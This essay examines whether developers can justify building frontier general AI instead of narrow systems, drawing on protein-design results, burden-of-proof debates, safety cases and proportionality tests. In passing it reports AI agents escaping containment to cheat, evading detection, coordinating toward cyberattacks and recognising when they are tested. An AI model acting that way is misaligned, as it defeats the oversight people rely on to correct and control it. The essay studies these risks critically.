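To keep the estimator neutral, the designers first attach a source to every claim in the training data. The system might learn that a manufacturer's leaflet calls a vaccine safe, for example, and would have to infer from the rest of the evidence whether the leaflet is right. The designers also ensure that training never rewards the estimator for the effects of its answers. Predicting that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and cause the failure, so a system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to cause the events it forecast. In training, the designers would therefore ask how likely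 failure would be if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such hypothetical questions.

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero published a safety case for the system in July 2026. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training penalises the errors this would involve. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments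 to test the argument's assumptions but does not yet have results, so Scientist AI is a serious research plan that developers cannot yet choose as an equal alternative.

### Evidence from protein science

Protein science is a good test of the first premise because specialised and general systems now do some of the same jobs. AlphaFold strongly supports the premise. Its developers have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins without needing a general model to make them.

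Narrow and general-purpose models are more closely matched in designing new proteins. Researchers often start with a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found binders for each of the five targets.

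According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of the binders. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 attached to their targets. The second experiment was to redesign the loops with which six small antibodies grip their target, and 128 of 182 new sequences worked.

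The table compares OpenAI's results with those of specialised models. Some of the figures come from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Binders that attached to their target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Successful designs around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
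| Successful designs with a requested overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Success at fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

Only the first row reports laboratory results, and RFdiffusion's figure comes from its original paper, which used a somewhat different set of targets. The other rows report computer tests, and the general models may have memorised parts of some of them. OpenAI's models were also weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. However, RFdiffusion is no longer the best specialised model. *Latent-X* (2025) reported that a newer one produced binders at a higher rate than RFdiffusion under identical conditions.

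General models have done better at designing protein binders by running specialised models. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools and screened the results. On one target, 40 percent of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent of those from human entrants in a competition. But Claude had up to 12,500 hours of chip time for a single 48-hour session, so part of that gap may be due to computing power.

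*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) examines how much of a specialist's expertise and labour an AI agent could supply, which seems to be a great deal. Specialists could have run the same tools themselves, but Anthropic says that designing binders for a single target has historically taken them weeks or months. For protein binders, specialised systems can therefore do the designing, and general AI mainly saves skilled labour and time.

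Narrow and general systems are also hard to separate. OpenAI built a protein model called GPT-4b micro from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of its general models. If the best narrow systems are built this way, someone has to train a general model first, although a small or old one may be enough.

### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the first premise. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and settled several other problems. Humans still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. Google DeepMind's specialised prover, AlphaProof, contributed to a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but general models have since proved much harder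 results.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that medicine will advance as fast as mathematics. A computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics quickly and with little computation, so an AI system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question. A general model's advantage in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that developing vaccines requires a general model.

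People can also get proofs from a general model without giving it much freedom. The model can write proofs on a computer with no internet access, and a proof checker can reject the invalid ones. This would remove much of the danger of using the model, though not the danger of training it. Existing models have already produced these results, so the results do not show that mathematicians need a more powerful model.

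### How dangerous narrow systems are

The second premise is most convincing for loss of control. AlphaFold cannot make plans or copy itself to another computer. By contrast, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents built on general models escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

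A narrow tool can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported making a drug-discovery model favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. A tool for designing proteins or viral genomes could similarly help someone make a virus more dangerous.

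Narrow tools often have weaker safeguards than general ones. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models and found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights for download, it can no longer filter requests or close accounts.

General models can make narrow tools even more dangerous. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work. Someone without training could use such a model to operate a tool that once required an expert, or to rebuild one that its owner had withdrawn. Without general models, the same tools would be useful to fewer attackers.

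The earlier illustration assumed that narrow systems would add only half a percentage point of danger. If misuse of biological tools that laboratories published without safeguards raised that figure to 2 points, and narrow systems cut other dangers only to 6 percent, the total would be 8 percent, one point higher than with frontier AI. A narrow system is therefore a less risky alternative only if its developers control who can use its most dangerous functions. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could also misuse Scientist AI, and that governments or developers would have to restrict access to it.

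### Whether tools stay tools

People can also assemble safe components into a dangerous system. Claude turned a collection of protein tools into an agent that worked largely by itself for up to two days. A text predictor similarly becomes an agent when a developer connects it to the internet, gives it a goal and lets it choose the next step. This has shrunk Aguirre's category of systems that are general and intelligent but not autonomous.

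In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that competition would push developers from tools to agents. Requiring a person to approve every step slows a system down, so firms that drop this requirement will outcompete the rest. Agents may also become more capable than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. If Branwen is right, a world that builds only tools will eventually build agents too, and the risk of the narrow route includes the risk from those agents. LawZero's researchers are already working on agentic extensions of their predictor, which lends his argument some support.

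Drexler answers that customers mostly want bounded tasks done, and that nobody needs an AI with open-ended goals to design a drug. This is true of drugs, but an owner who wants to make as much money as possible would value a system that looked for opportunities by itself, which no bounded service does.

Aguirre treats this competitive pressure as a reason for laws. If a firm that removes human approval is fully liable for what its agent does, removing it may no longer be profitable. This depends on enforcement, which is harder between countries, where the same competition operates. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback if society builds agents anyway. Developers could limit an agent's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, let it plan only a short way ahead and have a trustworthy system check its proposals.

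The strength of this pressure depends on the work. A day's wait for human approval is a serious handicap to a stock trader, but it hardly matters in a vaccine trial that lasts for months. Branwen's argument is therefore weakest for some of the benefits that developers most often cite. It shows that a developer acting alone may be unable to keep its rivals to the safer route, but not that tools are less effective at producing those benefits. The difficulty of restraining rivals is a reason for governments to act, but it does little to excuse the developer.

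### A worked example: pandemic vaccines

Suppose a government wants to shorten the time between sequencing a new virus and authorising a vaccine. The table gives invented figures, in days. The total for current methods is close to the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took.

| Stage | Current methods | With narrow AI | With more capable general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 10 | 2 | 1 |
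| Laboratory tests and planning of trials | 80 | 48 | 29 |
| Human trials and manufacturing | 240 | 150 | 140 |
| Total | 330 | 200 | 170 |

Narrow and general AI both save a lot of time, and they are almost equally good at design. General AI's advantage is mostly in the second stage, where people have to plan trials, write applications and coordinate many organisations. No single specialised tool does all of that.

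Narrow AI is 30 days slower in this example, so it is not an equally effective alternative, and the strict necessity test does not rule out general AI. If the disease would kill 20,000 people a day during that month, choosing narrow AI would mean 600,000 more deaths in each such pandemic. That is a powerful reason to want general AI, and a proportionality assessment would have to include both those deaths and the extra danger.

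But the government has other ways to save 30 days. It could pay for standby factories, approve trial plans in advance or hire more people to do the paperwork. It could also use existing general models for the planning. If narrow AI combined with these measures took 170 days, the alternative would be equal and the developer's necessity claim would fail. A fair comparison therefore has to include non-AI spending.

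Narrow AI might instead cover only part of the danger. Suppose specialised tools could quickly produce vaccines for virus families that scientists already understand, and these families account for nine tenths of expected pandemic deaths. General AI would then be unnecessary for nine tenths of the benefit. A developer could still argue that general AI is necessary for unfamiliar viruses, but would have to show that it could deal with them, and only the remaining tenth of the benefit would count against its risks.

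The evidence on vaccines is thin but favours the narrow route. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein nanoparticle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed by computer. The university's Institute for Protein Design (2025) later reported that, in mice, delivering designed nanoparticles by mRNA, the method behind Moderna's vaccine, produced up to 28 times as many antibodies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are further from a vaccine, because researchers must still show that a protein that attaches to its target is also specific, stable, active and safe.

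### The comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the first premise by giving several teams the same problem, budget and computing power. One team would consist of human specialists with narrow tools. Another would also have an existing general model, and a third would have the new model whose necessity is in dispute. Each would try to develop protection against several viruses that were absent from all the models' training data, and laboratories would test the results without knowing which team had produced them.

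Anthropic's study made part of the comparison needed. Adaptyv, the company that tested the proteins, says that the different versions of Claude had similar prompts and access to the same public tools. But the targets came from earlier public competitions and benchmarks, the study did not give human specialists the same computing power, and it did not test the proteins beyond binding. A vaccine comparison would have to go at least as far as testing protection in animals, and measure the time each team spent planning trials and preparing to manufacture.

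The organisers should decide in advance how much slower or less effective the narrow route may be and still count as adequate, so that nobody can set that limit after seeing the results. They should also report each benefit separately, as Gryphon Scientific did for gain-of-function research.

The second premise needs its own tests. Biosecurity specialists could measure how much each set of systems helps a novice to plan an attack, with its safeguards on and with them removed. Others could count how often an agent breaks its instructions, and check whether its operators can always stop it. These tests would rank the systems fairly well on misuse risk. They would be less reliable for loss of control, because models can detect when they are being tested, and developers have to build the new model before anyone can test it. Developers could reduce the second problem by training in stages, running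 the comparison at each stage, and stopping once the safer teams could match any benefit a larger model brought.

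## Who must prove that the risk is necessary

Nobody has yet compared narrow and general AI on equal terms, so regulators will have to decide about the next large model on inconclusive evidence. Their decision may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

### Burdens, standards and reasons

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, while a standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. An American state that wants to confine a patient bears the burden and has to meet a higher standard than the claimant in an ordinary civil case. The Siracusa Principles put the burden on states that limit rights, but the Principles don't set a standard of proof.

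A duty to offer reasons is different from a duty to persuade. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes an attitudinal burden, to have enough evidence for what one believes, from a dialectical burden, to give arguments for it in a discussion. A developer with strong but secret evidence that the world needs its model would meet only the attitudinal burden, while one that published a long argument based on thin evidence would meet only the dialectical burden. Neither burden requires convincing anyone else, whereas an applicant for a licence has to convince the licensing office.

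*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that one-sided burdens of proof are exceptions. In most discussions, everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it, and no view wins by default. The standard examples of one-sided burdens come from law and formal debate, which do not aim primarily at the truth. A court, for instance, has to end a case even if the facts remain unclear. Similarly, a company either starts a training run or does not, even while scholars leave open whether narrow AI would be enough.

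### The public-health rule and its critics

Childress and colleagues put the burden on proponents of coercion but often require only a good-faith belief supported by reasons. This low standard makes sense in an epidemic, because officials answer to courts and voters, and trying a milder measure first could lead to deaths.

Most frontier developers could probably meet the same standard. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written at length about why he builds AI, and there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But good faith does little to protect the public when someone also profits from acting on their belief.

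Allen and Selgelid place the burden of proof on both sides. They ask for delay to be justified, and they argue that people who propose an alternative should show that it would work. Otherwise anyone could block a measure by saying that something milder might do as well. An opponent of frontier AI who says only that narrow systems might cure the same diseases has not yet given regulators a reason to refuse a licence. Allen and Selgelid's graded approach would also let officials consider how confident they are that a measure's moral drawbacks are small, so weak evidence would still count a little.

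A rule that critics must prove an alternative would be good enough needs adjusting for AI because critics have less access to evidence than developers. Any researcher can study food labels, but developers control the frontier models and most of the data about them. A critic may therefore be unable to prove that an older model would be good enough. It would be fairer for the critic to name a credible alternative and for the developer to provide the data needed to assess it.

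### The kidney-market argument

In *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof*, Koplin and Selgelid criticise an argument by the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards. Because people die waiting for kidneys and a legal market could plausibly supply more, she starts with a presumption in favour of a market and requires opponents to prove that a ban is justified. Developers reason in much the same way when they start with the diseases AI might cure and ask critics to prove the danger.

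Koplin and Selgelid reply that opponents of organ sales can also start with a presumption, such as one against exposing poor people to pressure to sell their organs. Even people who want only to increase the supply of kidneys could start with a presumption in favour of wasting fewer donated organs or expanding exchanges between pairs of donors and patients. The hope of cures supports a presumption in favour of frontier AI models, but it also supports one in favour of narrow systems, and the chance of catastrophe supports one against frontier models.

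They also point out that failing to prove an objection does not show that it is wrong. Radcliffe Richards sets aside evidence of harm to kidney sellers because it comes from black markets, so opponents could get evidence she would accept only after a government had legalised the trade. A rule that made critics prove that a particular model would escape human control would have the same flaw, because the most convincing proof would be an escape.

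Considering objections one at a time can also hide their combined weight. A buyer might prefer the safest car to a cheaper one and also to a more reliable one, yet give up some safety for a car that is both cheaper and more reliable. Similarly, a regulator could find that neither the risk of misuse nor the risk of loss of control was enough to stop a training run, and overlook that the two together were enough.

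In an earlier article, *Burden of proof in bioethics* (2015), the same two philosophers conclude that the burden ultimately falls on policymakers, who must choose the policy with the best reasons behind it. This is good advice, but a policymaker who has weighed all the reasons may still be unsure which policy that is.

### Setting the standard by the cost of mistakes

Criminal courts require near certainty because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Koplin and Selgelid doubt that such standards suit individual arguments about policy, since several weak arguments can add up to a strong case. Regulators can avoid that problem by applying the standard to the decision as a whole.

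Let p be the probability, after weighing every argument together, that frontier AI is necessary. Let A be the loss from allowing it when it is unnecessary, and R the loss from refusing it when it is necessary. Allowing it is better if p × R > (1 − p) × A, which is equivalent to p > A / (A + R).

In the earlier illustration, frontier AI leaves a total danger of 7 percent. Suppose narrow systems would leave 4.5 percent if they worked well and 8 percent if they worked badly. Allowing frontier AI when narrow systems would have worked well adds 2.5 percentage points of danger, and refusing it when they would have worked badly adds 1 point. Regulators should allow frontier AI only if they think there is more than a 71 percent chance (2.5 / 3.5) that narrow systems would work badly. The developer must therefore prove that they would, to a standard somewhat above "more likely than not".

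If narrow systems that worked badly would achieve nothing, leaving the danger at 10 percent, a wrong refusal would add 3 points to the danger. The threshold would fall to 45 percent (2.5 / 5.5), and the burden would shift slightly towards the developer's opponents. But regulators can reverse a refusal when they learn more, so society may lose only a year or two of benefits, which raises the threshold again.

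### "Others will build it anyway"

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argues that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the rewards are huge, the cost falls every year, and a growing number of groups are trying to build it. Stopping them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it.

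Even if this is true, it shows only that one developer's restraint would not remove the danger, not that the danger is necessary for the benefit. To support the claim, a developer would need evidence of how soon a rival could build a comparable model, whether the rival would be less careful, and how much the developer's own progress makes rivals hurry. The three OpenAI leaders estimated none of these. They proposed an international inspectorate and suggested that tracking computation and energy use might make it work. If inspectors could enforce a speed limit that way, they could probably enforce a much lower one.

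Two recent delays provide some evidence that a company can pause briefly without losing its place among the leaders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies are still among the leaders. A delay of several years might let a competitor take the lead, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

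An agreement among developers would weaken the claim further. Three companies may each be right that the other two would go ahead, but together they could still stop. In September, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the industry to put competition aside and that a coordinated plan might be coming.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes this passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland therefore accepts that rivals could make building AI necessary, but wants governments to find out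 by negotiating. Until governments try to negotiate, no developer can show that an agreement is impossible.

### "Safety research needs frontier models"

Anthropic made this claim in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), arguing that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers without such systems might make little progress on them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) makes a related argument for "iterative deployment", releasing models in stages so that society can learn to deal with each level of ability. Altman's example is GPT-2, an early model whose weights OpenAI worried about publishing. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led the company to this strategy.

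A developer could support the claim by listing safety findings that researchers made on frontier models and could not have made on smaller ones. One plausible example is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which can undermine almost any safety test. Researchers could hardly have studied this in models too weak to do it. But today's models already do it, so to justify a more capable model, a developer would have to name a safety question that existing models cannot help answer, and Altman does not name one. The GPT-2 example shows that a fear was exaggerated, which OpenAI might also have learned by giving a few outside researchers access to the model.

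Amodei's own proposal counts against the claim. He wants developers to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which suggests that safety researchers need more time more than they need better models. The claim also justifies fewer frontier projects than now exist, because researchers from several organisations could study the same model.

### "The benefits cannot wait"

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They cite faster scientific discovery, help finding treatments, and defence against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

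Curing diseases sooner is a good reason to care about speed, but a developer who claims that the risk is necessary would have to show how much sooner the next model would deliver a particular cure than existing models and narrow systems could. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei explained why AI might greatly speed up biology and discussed how far slow experiments and clinical trials would hold it back. But he compared powerful AI with the ordinary pace of research, so even if his forecast is correct, it doesn't show how much a safer kind of AI could do. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a broader complaint about Amodei's later essays. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Amodei does more to assert than to argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

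Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If Anthropic's next model would end those deaths, and each week's delay to the model delayed the cure by a week, a six-week delay would lead to more than a million additional deaths. Amodei chose to delay anyway, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Perhaps he expected trials and manufacturing to take so long that the six weeks would hardly matter, or perhaps he thought the extra safety justified the harm from waiting. In either case, he accepted a short delay in the benefits.

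### Klotz's argument for a burden on developers

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that people who want to build general AI should have to show that its risks are manageable. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven, so the people running research programmes should explain why they want to create more of it.

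The evolutionary evidence is limited because it includes only one generally intelligent species, which has not died out. Klotz acknowledges this, and also that the many extinct relatives of long-lived species are easy to overlook. Even a much longer human record would be little evidence of whether a particular AI model was safe.

Klotz uses the precautionary principle to argue from uncertainty to a burden of proof. But the paper's version of the principle is only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. That allows governments to act without proof of danger, but it does not require developers to prove anything. Klotz also does not define "manageable", so the proposal assigns a burden of proof without setting a standard for meeting it.

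Practical reasons also favor putting the burden on developers. They choose to create the risk, they have most of the evidence, and they can pay for the research. Because they would lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive, they would also have a reason to collect more, which they might avoid doing if they won by default.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator must convince the regulator that a platform is safe enough before running it.

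*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer might use: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that reliable AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test but gets harder to make as models improve. LawZero's safety case for Scientist AI is mainly an argument from trustworthiness.

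People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that a type with a 30-year record was safe. AI developers might make the same mistake if they assume a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe. A regulator could guard against this by paying an independent team to write the best case against each model.

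### Proving safety and proving necessity

If a safety case showed convincingly that a model added only a tiny risk, the developer would hardly need to prove that the model was necessary. But proving that a model is necessary does not show that it is safe. A model might be the only way to find a cure and still carry a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, and regulators would then have to decide whether the cure was worth that risk.

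Necessity therefore matters for the danger that remains after the developer adds safeguards. In the earlier illustration, outside testing cut frontier AI's danger from 3 points to 1. A safety case would have to show that the figure was 1. The developer would also have to explain why people should accept that remaining point when narrow systems might bring the same benefit with half a point of danger.

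British offshore operators already have to prove part of the case that their risks are necessary. They must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they have to consider safer ways of running the platform, but they do not have to show that the country needs the oil.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. That is true, and better training and safeguards would improve a safety case, but they cannot show that the project is necessary.

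Most evidence of safety comes from testing a model after training, when some of the danger already exists. But regulators can compare a planned model with its alternatives before training starts, so they could ask for proof of necessity first. A developer can't prove that no alternative exists, but regulators could reasonably require it to respond to each credible alternative that a reviewer or critic names.

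### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In their November post, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each one, a developer would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place". The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

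This puts the burden on developers but leaves the standard open. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short comment that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But until someone has the power to reject a developer's evidence, developers can meet their burden by offering reasons that persuade no one.

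They suggest measuring progress towards the limits by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

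Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Models can therefore become more capable without any change in their loss.

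In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with published weights, scores on a general index of ability rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies' unpublished models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A developer could then make its models much more capable while staying below the cap, and never have to demonstrate any safeguards.

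Kaplan's objection is about when a developer should have to prove something. A better measure might answer it, but would not change what the developer has to prove. Under the proposal, a company with good safeguards could pass a limit even if a weaker model would have brought the same benefits. Altman and Brockman do say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. To decide that, people would have to ask what the extra intelligence was for and whether a less capable system would be enough.

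## Proportionality when the risk falls on everyone

Building a more capable system may be wrong even if no less capable one would be enough. In Häggström's taxi example, jumping the drawbridge would probably save the passenger five minutes and nothing milder would, so it is both effective and necessary. But for a passenger with 40 years left to live, the 1 percent chance of death is an expected loss of almost five months of life.

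Proportionality easily rules out the jump because the odds are clear and the gain is trivial. Häggström notes three ways in which an AI release differs. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, the possible gains and losses are both far larger, and developers, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they endanger. Häggström thinks all three call for more restraint, but it is doubtful that larger stakes do, since a model that cured major diseases would be worth much more than five minutes.

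### Birch's four tests

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, argues that states should take "proportionate precautions" against urgent and credible threats of grave harm. For Birch, a precaution is proportionate if it passes four tests, so the word covers much more than the final weighing of benefits against costs:

1. Permissibility in principle: the measure could be ethically acceptable in the right circumstances. This excludes anything that violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture, and anything that departs too far from the public's shared values.
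2. Adequacy: the measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would.
3. Reasonable necessity: the measure imposes no harm or cost beyond what adequacy reasonably requires. For example, the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, but did not ban all synthetic pesticides.
4. Consistency: the measure fits with the government's other policies and does not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. Any break with precedent needs a reason.

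None of these tests is simply a comparison of benefits and burdens. People have to make that comparison when they choose an acceptable level of risk, when they ask whether the burdens can be justified to those who bear them, and when they compare the original threat with any new one.

Birch applies the tests to border closures during COVID-19. In March 2020, Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan shut out foreign nationals and made returning citizens quarantine in hotels. The right to travel is not absolute, so these measures were permissible in principle. Birch thinks a package that included closed borders plausibly reduced the risk at least as much as any other. It is less clear that the measures were reasonably necessary, because Australia capped arrivals at the number its quarantine hotels could hold when it might have let some citizens isolate at home. Whether home isolation would have been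 safe enough depends partly on how many people would have broken the rules. The consistency test would also require officials to consider whether closing the border could cause food shortages.

School closures are a harder case. In late January 2021, with British schools closed, the government's scientific advisers estimated that each infected person was infecting between 0.7 and 1.1 others on average. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1, and the advisers thought reopening schools would raise it by 10 to 50 percent. Birch concludes that there was no room to reopen even partially. But on those figures, the number after reopening could have been between 0.77 and 1.65, so the conclusion depends on how much risk of renewed growth people would accept.

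Closures also harmed children, through lost learning, isolation and a greater risk of abuse. Some critics argued that precaution therefore required keeping schools open. Birch thinks this objection would have been very strong against a strategy modellers described in March 2020, which would have closed schools two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. It was weaker against one or two closures, because a good recovery programme could repair some of the damage.

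Birch's tests also apply to AI. A licensing law is a precaution, and so is frontier AI if developers offer it as protection against pandemics and war. Frontier AI would then have trouble passing the consistency test, because in the earlier illustration it cut other risks from 10 percent to 4 percent but added 3 percentage points of its own, a new threat that calls for further precautions.

### The case for a citizens' assembly

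Birch doubts that cost-benefit analysis can settle these questions. Early in an epidemic, the range of plausible probabilities may be too wide to give a clear answer. People also differ reasonably in their attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 4 years of healthy life to an even chance of 10 years or none, although the gamble is worth 5 years on average. Birch also doubts that any common unit can measure both children's lost schooling and the lives that closing schools might save.

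Birch would therefore have experts estimate the effects of each option and ordinary citizens decide what is acceptable. The government would keep about 6,000 randomly selected people on standby, each for about a year. In an emergency, 150 to 300 of them would meet online, question scientists, and vote on whether the threat was urgent, credible and grave. If they decided it was, they or a second group would apply the four tests to a shortlist of responses.

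Birch acknowledges worries about the speed, competence and accountability of such an assembly, and about its dependence on its advisers. Speed would matter less for AI, because an assembly could meet well before a large training run starts, whereas in an epidemic even a day's delay can be disastrous.

The advisers' choice of words could still sway the vote. British officials use a scale that describes a 5 percent probability as a "remote chance", and Birch objects that 1 in 20 is not that remote. The phrase would be seriously misleading if the event were human extinction.

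### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, said his own might be as high as 2 percent.

Häggström presents this figure as a limit on the risk of extinction from AI, justified by the hope that AI would save people from other dangers. But Aaronson had offered to accept the risk in exchange for knowledge. The next month, he explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the figure had not been a forecast. He then gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving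 humanity.

AI is worth having if it prevents more extinction risk than it causes, since both sides of that trade are the same kind of risk. Knowledge is a different kind of benefit, and someone with little interest in physics might reasonably set the acceptable risk of extinction for it near zero. The case for risking extinction to gain knowledge also weakens as questions are answered. One of Aaronson's examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI systems helped to produce in November 2026, so that proof is no longer a reason to take further risk.

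Accepting a risk for oneself is also different from imposing it on others. A 2 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and most of those people have never been asked how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

### Adding up the releases

As Häggström warned, a limit on each model's risk does not limit the total risk. If each release has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for p = 0.02.

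| Number of releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the total risk below 2 percent over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be less than about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Häggström counts every company's releases, so the count could reach 35 quickly.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that all such models share a fatal flaw, and otherwise they are all safe. The total risk then stays at 2 percent, however many models developers release. But if each new model is more capable and more dangerous than the last, the total could rise faster than in the table.

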